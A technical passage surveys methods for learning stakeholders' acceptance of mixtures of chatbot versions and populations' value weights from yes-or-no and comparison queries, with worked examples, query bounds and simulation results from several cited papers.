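In their model, a mixture $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ of $m$ versions sends a share $x_j$ of requests to version $j$. A stakeholder with hidden utilities $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each between 0 and 1, and a hidden threshold $\tau$ accepts it exactly when

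$$u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots + u_mx_m \ge \tau.$$

Except where value weights come up explicitly, the results below concern these utilities over whole versions.

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* gives an example with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1% of risky prompts and refuses 2% of harmless requests. If a share $s$ of conversations goes to the strict version, the mixture gives $1 - 0.8s$ percent harmful replies and $2 + 10s$ percent refusals, so each stakeholder's limit on either rate sets a limit on $s$.

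| Stakeholder | Requirement | Acceptable share of strict traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | At most 0.5% harmful replies | At least 62.5% |
| Hospital | At most 9% refusals | At most 70% |
| Regulator | At most 0.3% harmful replies | At least 87.5% |

The safety team rejects the lenient version and the hospital rejects the strict one, but both accept any mixture that sends between 62.5% and 70% of traffic to the strict version. The regulator accepts none of these mixtures.

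### Finding one stakeholder's limit

With two versions, the developer can find a limit by binary search. The safety team accepts the strict version alone and rejects the lenient one alone, so its limit, the smallest share of strict traffic it accepts, lies between 0% and 100%. The team rejects sending 50% of traffic to the strict version, accepts 75%, accepts 62.5% and rejects 56.25%. After eight such questions, the developer knows that the limit lies between 62.1% and 62.5%.

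Choo and colleagues extend this to any number of versions with a procedure they call LearnHyperplane.

1. Ask about each version on its own. A stakeholder who accepts them all accepts every mixture, because a mixture's utility is an average of the versions' utilities. For the same reason, a stakeholder who rejects them all rejects every mixture. In both cases, the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, pick one rejected version. Mix it with each accepted version in turn, and use binary search to find the turning point, which is the smallest share of the accepted version that makes the mixture acceptable.
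3. Pick an accepted version whose turning point was below 100%, and find its turning point with each of the other rejected versions. If there is no such version, the stakeholder accepts only mixtures that leave out every rejected version, and the procedure stops.
4. Compute the stakeholder's acceptance rule from the $m-1$ turning points.

One stakeholder in the paper has utilities of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 for versions 1, 2 and 3, and a threshold of 0.7, so version 2 is the only one they accept on its own. A mixture of versions 1 and 2 becomes acceptable when version 2 makes up 62.5% of it, and a mixture of versions 2 and 3 when version 2 makes up 40%. The developer gives version 1 a coefficient of 0 and chooses the other two so that both of these mixtures score exactly 1. The stakeholder accepts a mixture exactly when $1.6x_2 + 0.6x_3 \ge 1$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the shares of versions 2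 and 3. The developer can use this rule to predict the answer for every mixture of the three versions without knowing the original utilities.

Binary search alone only narrows the range that contains a turning point. To find the point exactly, Choo and colleagues assume that all utilities and thresholds are multiples of a small number $\varepsilon$. Every turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most $1/\varepsilon$, and two different such fractions are at least $\varepsilon^2$ apart. Once the remaining range is no wider than $\varepsilon^2/2$, it contains only one candidate. The chatbot example fits $\varepsilon = 0.1$ if the safety team's utility is one minus the percentage of harmful replies, which makes the utilities 0.8 and 0 and the threshold 0.5. The limit is then 5/8, the only fraction between 62.1% and 62.5% with a denominator of at most 10. Each search takes about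 $\log_2(2/\varepsilon^2)$ questions, and the whole procedure takes on the order of $m\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose one stakeholder wants at least a share $t$ of strict traffic and another wants at most $t$. Only $t$ itself satisfies both, and it could be any real number between 0 and 1. There are more real numbers than finite lists of yes-or-no answers, so no method that always stops can find every possible $t$. In practice the assumption makes little difference. Suppose rounding changes each utility and threshold by at most $\varepsilon$. A mixture that exceeds every true threshold by at least $2\varepsilon$ is still acceptable after rounding, and a mixture that is acceptable after rounding falls short of any true threshold by at most $2\varepsilon$.

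Assuming a single threshold on a single average is riskier. Consider a clinic that wants at most 0.5% harmful replies and at most 9% refusals. It accepts mixtures with 62.5% to 70% strict traffic but rejects both versions on their own. LearnHyperplane would stop at the first step and record that the clinic rejects everything, so the developer would wrongly conclude that no mixture is acceptable. The developer can avoid this by treating the two limits as two stakeholders and asking about each separately. Conversely, a hospital that objects to giving two patients different answers to the same question might accept either version but no mixture, and the procedure would record that it accepts everything. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* acknowledges that its model does not cover acceptability that depends on variance or on ambiguity about the randomisation.

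### When the answers reveal value weights

If a stakeholder's utility for a version is a weighted sum of known value scores, yes-or-no answers about whether mixtures are acceptable can sometimes reveal the weights. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* proves that the set of acceptable mixtures normally determines the utilities and the threshold up to a change of scale and a shift. The derivation below uses this fact but does not appear in any of the three papers on acceptability queries.

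Let $S$ be the $m \times d$ table of value scores, with a row for each version and a column for each value. A stakeholder with weights $w$ assigns the versions utilities $Sw$. The vector $g = Sw - \tau\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, lists the margin by which each version passes or fails the stakeholder's standard $\tau$.

1. The shares in a mixture sum to one, so the stakeholder accepts $x$ exactly when $g \cdot x \ge 0$.
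2. At a turning point, the margins cancel out. If a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of accepted version $a$ and $1-\alpha$ of rejected version $k$ is exactly at the threshold, then $\alpha g_a + (1-\alpha)g_k = 0$. The answers therefore determine the ratios between margins, but not their size. The developer learns $\lambda g$ for some unknown positive $\lambda$.
3. The $d+1$ unknown numbers in $\lambda w$ and $\lambda\tau$ satisfy the $m$ equations $S(\lambda w) - (\lambda\tau)\mathbf{1} = \lambda g$. These equations have exactly one solution if $S$ with a column of ones added has rank $d+1$, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. This requires at least $d+1$ versions.
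4. The weights sum to one, so the entries of $\lambda w$ sum to $\lambda$. Dividing by that sum gives $w$ and $\tau$.

Step 2 works for any stakeholder who rejects at least one version and accepts another with room to spare.

For example, suppose the safety team has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.65, and the developer has four versions with the following scores.

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness | Privacy | Overall score | Turning point with A |
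|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 60% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 50% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 92.6% |

The developer sees the value scores and finds the turning points by asking, but does not see the overall scores. The turning points imply that the margins of A, B, C and D are in the proportions 2, −3, −2 and −25. Writing $v$ for $\lambda w$ and subtracting the equations for B, C and D from the equation for A gives

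$$0.4v_1 - 0.5v_2 = 5, \quad 0.3v_1 - 0.1v_2 - 0.4v_3 = 4, \quad 0.5v_1 + 0.1v_3 = 27.$$

The solution is $v = (50, 30, 20)$, which sums to 100, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Version A scores 67 on this scale with a margin of 2, so the threshold is 65, or 0.65 after dividing by 100.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the developer needs four questions about single versions and 15 for each of the three turning points, or 49 in total. That is about three times the 16 comparisons that locate the same weights to within about 0.002, but the developer also learns the threshold and only has to ask about mixtures it could deploy. Small errors have little effect here, since an error of one percentage point in one turning point changes no weight by more than about 0.012. The effect would be larger if the four score profiles lay close to a single plane.

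If the rank is too low and all the weights are positive, other combinations of weights and thresholds produce exactly the same answers. For example, suppose the strict chatbot scores 1 on safety and 0 on helpfulness, and the lenient chatbot scores the reverse. A safety team with a safety weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.625 then accepts the same mixtures of the two as a team with a safety weight of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.575. No further question about these two versions can distinguish the team that cares only about safety from the one that also values helpfulness but has a lower threshold. Comparison queries about existing versions have the same limit.

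### A mixture that everyone accepts

A developer who has learned every stakeholder's acceptance rule can use linear programming to find a mixture that satisfies them all, or to show that none exists. Learning the rules of $n$ stakeholders takes on the order of $nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. Choo and colleagues' adaptive method uses fewer, because the developer learns a stakeholder's rule only after that stakeholder has rejected a proposal.

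In the chatbot example it works as follows, if the developer prefers strict traffic when it has a choice.

1. The developer proposes 100% strict traffic. The safety team accepts and the hospital rejects.
2. The developer runs LearnHyperplane on the hospital, which takes ten questions at a precision of 0.1, and finds the limit of 70%.
3. It proposes 70%, the most strict traffic the hospital allows. The safety team accepts and the regulator rejects.
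4. It learns the regulator's limit of 87.5% with ten more questions. No mixture has at most 70% and at least 87.5% strict traffic, so the search ends.

This takes 24 questions, compared with 30 for learning all three limits, and the developer never learns the safety team's exact limit. Without the regulator, the search would have ended with the 70% proposal after 13 questions. That proposal leaves the hospital no slack, because the method always proposes the largest share of strict traffic that the known limits allow. A cautious developer would lower the share a little and check again with the safety team.

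When the search fails, the developer can also identify a small group of stakeholders whose requirements conflict, without asking any more questions. In the example, these are the hospital and the regulator. By Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, such a group never needs more than $m$ members. Searching further among the existing versions is pointless, so the developer has to build a new version or persuade one of these stakeholders to relax its standard.

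In the worst case, the adaptive method saves no questions. If every stakeholder eventually rejects a proposal, the developer learns every rule anyway and also asks up to about $n^2/2$ questions to check proposals, so the bound is of order $n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Asking the likely objectors first helps. If only $R$ stakeholders ever reject a proposal before the developer has learned their rules, the total is of order $(n + m\log(1/\varepsilon))R$. A wrong guess about who will object may add questions, but the final answer is still correct.

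For large numbers of stakeholders, Choo and colleagues give a randomised method.

1. Give every stakeholder the same sampling weight.
2. Draw a random sample of $16(m-1)^2$ places according to these weights, and learn the rules of the stakeholders drawn.
3. Find a mixture that satisfies the sample, and ask every stakeholder about it. If there is no such mixture, stop, since no mixture can satisfy everyone.
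4. If anyone rejects the mixture, double the sampling weights of those who did and draw again.

This works because a few stakeholders always determine the outcome. There is a group of at most $m$ whose requirements either fix the final mixture or rule out every mixture. Each failed proposal draws a rejection from at least one member of this group, so the group's sampling weights keep doubling. The other rejecters' weights double too, but on average the rejecters hold only a small part of the total weight, so the total grows slowly. Before long, the whole group is likely to be in the sample. The expected number of rounds is of order $m\log n$, and the expected number of questions is of order

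$$nm\log n + \min\{n,\ m^3\log n\}\cdot m\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The developer learns only a small fraction of the stakeholders' rules when $n$ is much larger than $m^3\log n$, as with thousands of customers and a handful of versions. But with five versions, each sample has 256 places, so for a few dozen stakeholders the method amounts to learning every rule.

A correct method must ask every stakeholder at least once before it declares a mixture unanimously acceptable, since a stakeholder who has not answered might reject everything. Greater precision also requires more questions. Suppose there are $m$ versions and $m$ stakeholders, each of whom wants at least a certain share of a different version, and the required shares add up to 100%. Only one mixture satisfies them all, and at a precision of $\varepsilon$ there are so many candidates that finding it takes on the order of $(m-1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$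 questions. Choo and colleagues combine the two arguments to prove that, with $n$ stakeholders, $m$ versions and $n \geq m$, every correct method needs on the order of $(n-m) + (m-1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions in the worst case. Randomised methods need as many on average. The randomised upper bound is higher mainly because of repeated checks and extra factors of $m$.

### Choosing when requirements conflict

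With the regulator involved, the developer has to leave someone's requirement unmet. It could minimise either the number of stakeholders who reject the deployment or how far the deployment falls short of their requirements.

| Strict traffic | Harmful replies | Refusals | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44% | 9% | Regulator |
| 78.75% | 0.37% | 9.875% | Regulator and hospital |
| 87.5% | 0.30% | 10.75% | Hospital |
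| 100% | 0.20% | 12% | Hospital |

Counting rejections rules out 78.75% but leaves the other three tied, even though the hospital would get noticeably more refusals at 100% than at 87.5%.

Minimising the number of rejections is also computationally hard. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* proves that it is APX-hard even for a developer who knows every utility and threshold. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a result within an arbitrarily small percentage of the best possible. The proof encodes the known hard problem of choosing as few points as possible in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. Each of the $q$ points becomes a version, with one stakeholder who accepts a mixture only if that version gets at least $1/q$ of the traffic. Each link becomes a group of stakeholders who reject any mixture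 in which its two ends together get more than $1/q$. These groups are so large that the best mixture never makes one reject, so at least one end of every link gets less than $1/q$. The points that get less than $1/q$ are the chosen points, and each adds one rejection.

The problem is only this hard when there are many versions. With three versions, every mixture is a point in a triangle, and each stakeholder's limit is a line across it. At least one of the best mixtures lies where two lines meet, counting the triangle's edges as lines, so the developer can find it by checking all these points. With 500 stakeholders there are at most 126,253 points, which a computer can check easily. When only a few rejections are necessary, the developer can instead find a small group whose requirements conflict, such as the hospital and the regulator, try dropping each member in turn, and repeat until the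 remaining requirements are compatible.

Teh and Goldberg measure how far a rejected mixture falls short by its distance to the stakeholder's acceptance boundary. They cannot use the raw shortfall from the stakeholder's threshold, because yes-or-no answers do not fix the scale of the utilities. They combine the distances with the same power mean that Becquey and colleagues apply to harms, so a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest distances. Once the developer knows the boundaries, minimising the combined distance is a convex problem, which computers solve efficiently even with many versions.

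With two versions, the distance is proportional to the share of traffic that would have to move. At $p = 1$, every mixture from 70% to 87.5% strict traffic is equally good, because each point of traffic the regulator gains is one the hospital loses. At $p = 2$, the best mixture is the midpoint, 78.75%. Both stakeholders reject it, though each has a smaller shortfall than if the other got its way. If the regulator's limit is a legal requirement, this compromise is illegal. Teh and Goldberg say that safety requirements without exceptions should restrict which mixtures the developer considers. Here, that would mean at least 87.5% strict traffic, and the hospital's shortfall would be smallest at exactly 87.5%.

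Measuring distances in traffic also sets an exchange rate between harmful replies and refusals, and nobody chose that rate. Moving ten points of traffic changes harmful replies by 0.08 percentage points and refusals by one percentage point, so the method treats these two changes as equally serious. If the developer replaces one of the versions, the exchange rate changes even if stakeholders' values stay the same. An analyst still needs stakeholders' value weights to make the trade-off reflect how much people care about harm and refusals.

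For some stakeholders, no number of answers determines the distance. A regulator that certifies individual versions might accept only mixtures of the certified ones, and reject any traffic to an uncertified version. If there are two or more uncertified versions, Teh and Goldberg's model has infinitely many acceptance boundaries that fit every answer the regulator could give. These boundaries differ in how serious they make the use of each uncertified version. Teh and Goldberg propose planning for the largest distance consistent with the answers, which is the distance to the nearest acceptable mixture. If $b$ of the $n$ stakeholders are like this, the combined distance exceeds the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}(b/n)^{1/p}$. No method that relies on acceptability queries can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If one stakeholder in a hundred is like this, the bound is 0.014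 at $p = 1$ and 0.14 at $p = 2$, on a scale where no distance exceeds 1.41.

### Random samples and fixed panels

A developer with a million customers cannot ask them all. It can draw some at random, learn their acceptance rules, and choose the mixture that the fewest people in the sample reject. According to *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, if the sample has $k \ge m$ members, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of rejections in the whole population exceeds the minimum by at most

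$$8n\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(2ek/m) + \ln(8/\delta)}{k}}.$$

For an error that is a fixed fraction of $n$, the necessary sample size does not depend on $n$, so a developer with a million customers needs no larger a sample than one with a thousand. But the formula is very conservative. With three versions, it requires about 285,000 draws to guarantee with 95% confidence that the extra rejections amount to at most 10% of the population. Its practical use is to show what the sample size depends on.

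Sampling also works for distances. If every stakeholder accepts some version with room to spare, Teh and Goldberg show that the number of questions needed to get within $\alpha$ of the best combined distance does not depend on $n$ and grows like $\alpha^{-2p}$. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many questions at $p = 1$ and 16 times as many at $p = 2$, so a developer who chooses a larger $p$ to give more weight to the worst-off stakeholders has to ask many more questions.

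Many companies would instead consult the same internal teams and large customers every time. If there are at least three versions, consulting a fixed panel guarantees nothing for anyone outside it. The proof uses an adversary who chooses the other stakeholders' preferences after seeing what the developer does.

1. Everyone on the panel accepts exactly the mixtures of versions 1 and 2 and rejects any use of the other versions.
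2. The developer asks the panel as many questions as it likes and then chooses a mixture.
3. If the choice is anything other than version 1 alone, everyone outside the panel turns out to accept only version 1. If the choice is version 1, they turn out to accept only version 2.

Everyone outside the panel rejects the chosen deployment, although the whole population would have accepted another one. With 1,000 customers and a panel of 20, that is 980 avoidable rejections. Asking the panel more questions cannot help, and neither can choosing adaptively whom to ask next, as long as the method is deterministic. Teh and Goldberg prove a similar result for distances.

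The adversary is an extreme case, and a panel that resembles the other customers could do well. But the developer would need an independent reason to believe that the panel resembles them, whereas a random sample is representative with high probability. The guarantee from random sampling, however, covers only the share of stakeholders who reject the deployment, not any particular stakeholder. A regulator that is one of 10,000 parties will almost never appear in a sample of 100. The developer should ask such parties directly, treat their answers as constraints, and use random sampling for the rest.

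The evidence on typical performance comes from simulations in which every stakeholder answers exactly according to the model. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* reports tests on two kinds of random populations, 20 of each kind, with 500 stakeholders and three versions in each population. In every population, 85% of the stakeholders accept a particular mixture. Their margin of acceptance is at least 0.05 in the "separated" populations and smaller in the "near-threshold" ones. The table gives the average number of rejections above the minimum, as a percentage of the population.

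| Stakeholders sampled | Separated | Near-threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.81% | 6.25% |
| 120 | 1.67% | 1.36% |
| 480 | 0.43% | 0.23% |

A sample of 120 was therefore enough to get within ten rejections of the minimum on average, even though the formula above guarantees nothing at that size. Small samples were less reliable than their averages suggest, since with 30 stakeholders the excess was more than about 19% in one run in twenty in the separated populations. Drawing 100 different stakeholders at random led to about eight extra rejections on average, compared with a worst case of 400, which occurred in every test of the adversarial construction.

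The paper also tests a faster method for large numbers of versions. It replaces the count of rejections with a penalty that is zero for stakeholders who accept with a margin of at least $\eta$ and rises steadily as the margin shrinks and becomes a shortfall. With $\eta = 0.05$ and samples of 120, the average excess was 0.53% in the separated populations, lower than when minimising rejections in the sample directly, but 9.20% in the near-threshold populations. The penalty favours versions that give everyone a margin of 0.05, and when hardly anyone can have that margin, the method chooses versions that more stakeholders reject because they give others larger margins.

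Teh and Goldberg tested ways to divide a fixed budget of 3,200 questions among 1,000 simulated stakeholders when there are ten versions. Learning one stakeholder's boundary exactly takes 109 questions, so the budget is enough to do this for 29 stakeholders. In a population of five clusters with conflicting preferences, the best split they tried was 80 stakeholders with 40 questions each. After the ten questions about single versions, this leaves three or four questions per turning point instead of the eleven needed for an exact answer. The combined distance at $p = 2$ then exceeded the minimum by 0.006 on average. With only five stakeholders, the excess was 0.038, all of it because the sample was unrepresentative. With 320 stakeholders and ten questions each, the excess was about as large, but almost entirely because the boundaries were inaccurate.

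Whether it is better to question more people or ask each person more questions depends on the population. When Teh and Goldberg moved the thresholds in the clustered population closer to the middle of each stakeholder's utility range, asking 320 people ten questions each did as well as asking 80 people 40 each. A developer that does not know how demanding its stakeholders are could start with short interviews of many people, then ask some of them finer questions if most thresholds turn out to be extreme.

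## Learning a population's weights from one or two answers each

Developers who collect comparisons of chatbot responses often do not record who gave which answer, so they may have only one usable answer per person. A single comparison usually rules out only about half of the possible weights, so developers cannot recover any individual's weights. They may still be able to learn how weights are distributed across the population.

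*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes that distribution by its moments. The first moment is the average of everyone's weights. The second is the average of the products of two weights, and it shows how much people differ and which weights tend to go together. Higher moments use products of three or more weights, and all the moments together determine the distribution. The results apply to value weights if the scored features are values, but the paper's model differs from the one used so far in two ways. Weights can be negative, because some people may dislike a feature that others like, and each person's weights are scaled so that their squares sum to one.

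### The average from one comparison each

A person's choice between two outcomes depends only on the differences between the outcomes' scores. If the vector $q$ is the first outcome's scores minus the second's, a person with weights $\theta$ prefers the first outcome when $\theta \cdot q > 0$. Ge and colleagues estimate the average weights as follows.

1. Choose a direction $q$ at random, with all directions equally likely.
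2. Find two outcomes whose scores differ in that direction, and ask a new person to compare them.
3. Record $q$ if the person prefers the first outcome and zero if not.
4. Average the records over everyone and divide by a constant $c_d$ that depends only on the number of values $d$.

Suppose a person cares only about safety, and so prefers the first outcome whenever it is safer. In those questions, the first outcome is better on helpfulness as often as it is worse, and likewise on privacy, so those two components cancel in the average. This leaves a vector of length $c_d$ pointing towards safety, where $c_d$ is 1/4 for three values. The same argument applies to any other weights after a rotation, so each person contributes $c_d\theta$ on average, and the average over the whole population is $c_d$ times its average weights.

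The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of people is of order $(d/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$. Doubling the number of values doubles the number of people needed, and halving the error quadruples it. Half as many people are enough if the developer records $-q$ instead of zero when the person prefers the second outcome, and divides by $2c_d$. By direct calculation, the root-mean-square error with this change is at most 0.05 with 1,600 people for three values, and with about 3,500 people for six.

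### Two populations that single answers cannot separate

Suppose a chatbot's responses differ in two features, detail and humour. In one population, half the people want more detail and half want less, and nobody cares about humour. In another, half want more humour and half want less, and nobody cares about detail. With detail on the horizontal axis and humour on the vertical axis, the first population's weights point to 0° and 180°, and the second's to 90° and 270°.

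Half of each population prefers the first response in any single comparison the developer asks about, except when there are ties, such as when the first population compares two responses that differ only in humour. Ge and colleagues remove these ties by spreading each group slightly around its direction. Asking more people doesn't help the developer tell the populations apart, because the true percentages are the same in both.

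The developer can tell the populations apart by asking each person two questions, one in the 45° direction and one in the −45° direction.

| The person wants | Detailed and humorous, or brief and serious? | Detailed and serious, or brief and humorous? |
|---|---|---|
| More detail (0°) | Detailed and humorous | Detailed and serious |
| Less detail (180°) | Brief and serious | Brief and humorous |
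| More humour (90°) | Detailed and humorous | Brief and humorous |
| Less humour (270°) | Brief and serious | Detailed and serious |

In both populations, half the people choose the detailed response to each question and half choose the brief one. But in the first population everyone makes the same choice both times, while in the second everyone switches. To tell the populations apart, the developer needs a record of which two answers came from the same person, but not anyone's name.

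The average weights are zero in both populations, so every response has an average utility of zero. But more detail gives half of the first population a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while it leaves everyone in the second population at zero. A developer who wants to avoid dividing its users should therefore avoid changing the level of detail for the first population and the level of humour for the second.

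Single answers fail here because two people with opposite weights always prefer different responses, so together they add one vote to each side. For any direction, single answers therefore show only how many more people have weights pointing that way than the opposite way. The proof in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* implies that single answers show this difference for every direction if the developer asks enough people about enough pairs.

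Two answers from each person also let the developer learn the population's second moment, because both answers depend on the same weights. If the developer chooses the two directions independently and multiplies the two records, one person's result averages $c_d^2$ times the product of that person's weights. Averaging over the population then gives $c_d^2$ times the second moment. Multiplying records from different people would give only the product of the averages, which the developer already knows.

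By the same reasoning, $k$ comparisons per person identify the first $k$ moments. Ge and colleagues prove, however, that two comparisons per person identify every moment and so the whole distribution. One answer per person already determines all the odd moments (the first, third, fifth and so on). Every even-degree product of weights splits into two odd-degree products, and the developer can estimate one from each of a person's two answers.

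A single graded answer from each person can replace the pair. If people report whether they prefer the first response by at least some margin $\tau$, their answers identify the distribution for almost every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and its first two moments for every $\tau$ in that range. In the example, half of the people who care about detail strongly prefer a more detailed response, and nobody who cares only about humour does. But everyone must mean the same thing by "strongly". Ge and colleagues also do not bound the number of people needed, because near certain values of $\tau$ the answers contain almost no information about some moments.

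### When no weight is negative

The impossibility result depends on some people having opposite weights. It no longer holds when weights are non-negative, as they are supposed to be for safety, helpfulness and privacy.

Suppose there are two values, safety and helpfulness, and each person chooses between a safety gain of size $t$ and a helpfulness gain of size $1-t$. Someone with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ chooses safety when $tw_1 > (1-t)w_2$. Since the weights sum to one, this is the same as $w_1 > 1-t$. The share of people who choose safety at each $t$ is therefore the share whose safety weight exceeds $1-t$, so the developer can trace the whole distribution of weights by varying $t$ across people.

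For example, suppose everyone in one city puts a weight of 0.5 on safety and 0.5 on helpfulness, while in another city half the people have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half have the reverse. Both cities have the same average weights. But if people choose between a safety gain of 0.3 and a helpfulness gain of 0.7, nobody in the first city chooses safety, and half of the second city does. If the developer draws $t$ uniformly at random for each person and only counts the answers, the share choosing safety equals the average safety weight, which is 0.5 in both cities. To learn more than the average, the developer has to record which $t$ each person was given.

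The same is true for any number of values. This follows from Ge and colleagues' proof, although they do not discuss non-negative weights. One answer per person is enough to learn how many more people have weights in one direction than in the opposite direction. When weights are non-negative, nobody has weights in the opposite direction, so this difference is the number of people with weights in the first direction. This result assumes unlimited data. With three or more values, nobody has shown how many single answers it takes to estimate how much people's weights vary.

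The scaling of the weights also affects the average. Suppose 36% of people care only about safety and the other 64% weigh safety at 0.25 and helpfulness at 0.75. If everyone's weights sum to one, the average is 0.52 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness, so a full gain in safety is worth more than a full gain in helpfulness. If the squares of the weights sum to one instead, the second group's weights become 0.32 and 0.95, the average is 0.56 for safety and 0.61 for helpfulness, and the gain in helpfulness is worth more. The second convention gives people with mixed priorities more influence. We can't tell from people's answers which convention is right, because scaling a person's weights up or down changes none of their choices.

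### The cost of higher moments

To estimate the $k$th moment to within $\varepsilon$ from $k$ comparisons per person, a number of people of order

$$\frac{(2\pi)^k\, k\, d^{\lceil k/2\rceil}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

is enough, where $\lceil k/2\rceil$ is $k/2$ rounded up. Apart from the logarithm, the number for the second moment grows with $d$ just as it does for the average, but the constant is larger. With three values, the estimator that also uses answers in favour of the second outcome needs up to 6,400 people with two answers each to reach a typical error of 0.05, counting the errors in all nine entries together.

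If each person answers only two comparisons whatever the moment, the bound becomes

$$\frac{k(d+1)^{3k+2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta}.$$

Going from three values to six multiplies the upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate the third moment by about four if each person answers three comparisons, and by about 470 if each answers two. Better estimators may need far fewer people. Two answers per person identify the whole distribution, but this result is of little practical use until someone finds such an estimator.

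A developer who can choose how many questions to ask each person may prefer longer interviews. With three values, 16 comparisons determine one person's weights almost exactly. If people differ about as much as the safety team, the hospital and the regulator do, asking 100 random people 16 questions each estimates the average weights with a typical error of about 0.05. This takes 1,600 answers, about as many as the one-question survey, and also shows how the weights are distributed. Single questions make sense when people will answer only once, or when someone has already collected the data.

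These results all assume the developer can ask about every direction. A menu of a few real versions limits which directions the developer can ask about, for a population as well as for one stakeholder. Ge and colleagues do not resolve the population case under that limit.

### Anonymous comparisons of whole responses

Ge and colleagues can learn the average weights from anonymous answers because they know each outcome's scores and fix the scale of everyone's weights. Neither condition holds in ordinary training on human feedback, where a person may assign any utility to any response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons in this setting cannot rank responses by their average utility. This result concerns utilities over whole responses, not value weights.

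For example, suppose people choose between responses A and B according to the Bradley-Terry model. In one population, everyone's utility for A is 0.2 higher than for B. In another, two thirds of the people prefer A by 1.5, and the remaining third prefer B by 4.25. A has the higher average utility in the first population, but B's average is about 0.42 higher in the second. Both populations choose A in 55% of comparisons, so the developer can't tell them apart, however many people it asks.

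The weighted-sum model avoids this because it connects different questions. When the hospital keeps choosing a helpfulness gain even when the competing safety gain is more than twice as large, its answers show how strongly it prefers helpfulness. If every response has its own unrestricted utility, the answers to one question imply much less about the answers to the next. So a developer learning average weights from anonymous comparisons relies heavily on the value scores being right.

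Asking the same person twice helps here too. In the first population, the chance that someone chooses A both times is 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%. In the second it is 45%, because most of the people who choose A once are in the group that reliably prefers it. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much the difference in utility varies across people. They prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot do this from anonymous answers. They use the variance to correct direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction is approximate, but in a simulation with three types of users it moved the trained system from the compromise that standard training favoured to the two options with the highest average utility.

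Finding the policy with the best average utility exactly requires much more information. Shirali and colleagues also consider data in which someone of every type answers every comparison. A training method can then find that policy, but with more than three types of user, any direct method of the kind they study has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They tested one such method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot responses, with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length texts. The trained system agreed with the average utility on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for standard training. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical, since it uses all the data, although it needs more training and storage.

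### Learning scores, weights and groups together

The results so far assume either known value scores or none at all. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) try to learn both the scores and the weights. They assume that a society roughly agrees on what each value means, for example which of two train routes is more comfortable, but that groups weigh the values differently. The method needs two sets of comparisons, one in which people judge which option does better on a given value and one in which they choose the option they prefer overall.

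Neural networks compute the value scores, and each group has its own weights, which are positive and sum to one. The method alternates between two steps.

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights predict that person's choices best.
2. Adjust the scores and each group's weights to fit the members' choices better, while giving priority to scores that match the judgements about single values.

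This can get stuck in a poor solution, so an outer loop keeps several candidate solutions and randomly changes some of them, for example by adding or removing a group. The method also rewards solutions in which the groups' weights lead to different choices.

The data came from 388 Swiss train travellers who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues derived the comparisons on each individual value from the route data, not from travellers' own judgements. They used travel time for time efficiency and price for cost efficiency, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains.

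| Group | Travellers (average) | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Three groups predicted 84.5% of choices overall, compared with 80.7% for a single set of weights. This is about one more correct prediction for every three travellers. Part of the gain is automatic, because the method assigns people to groups using the same choices it then predicts. The groups also differ in trip purpose, which the method did not use, and this is some independent evidence that they are real. In the time group, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers, and in the cost group, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% of all travellers.

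The learned weights are harder to believe. With a single group, the method put nearly all the weight on comfort, as if travellers barely cared about time or money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this happened because, in 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had a shorter interval between trains, so the constructed judgements did not rank them by comfort. In those cases, the network could give the higher comfort score to whichever route people chose. The judgements also rank the routes without fixing the range of the comfort scores, so a comfort weight of 0.92 cannot be read as a swing weight.

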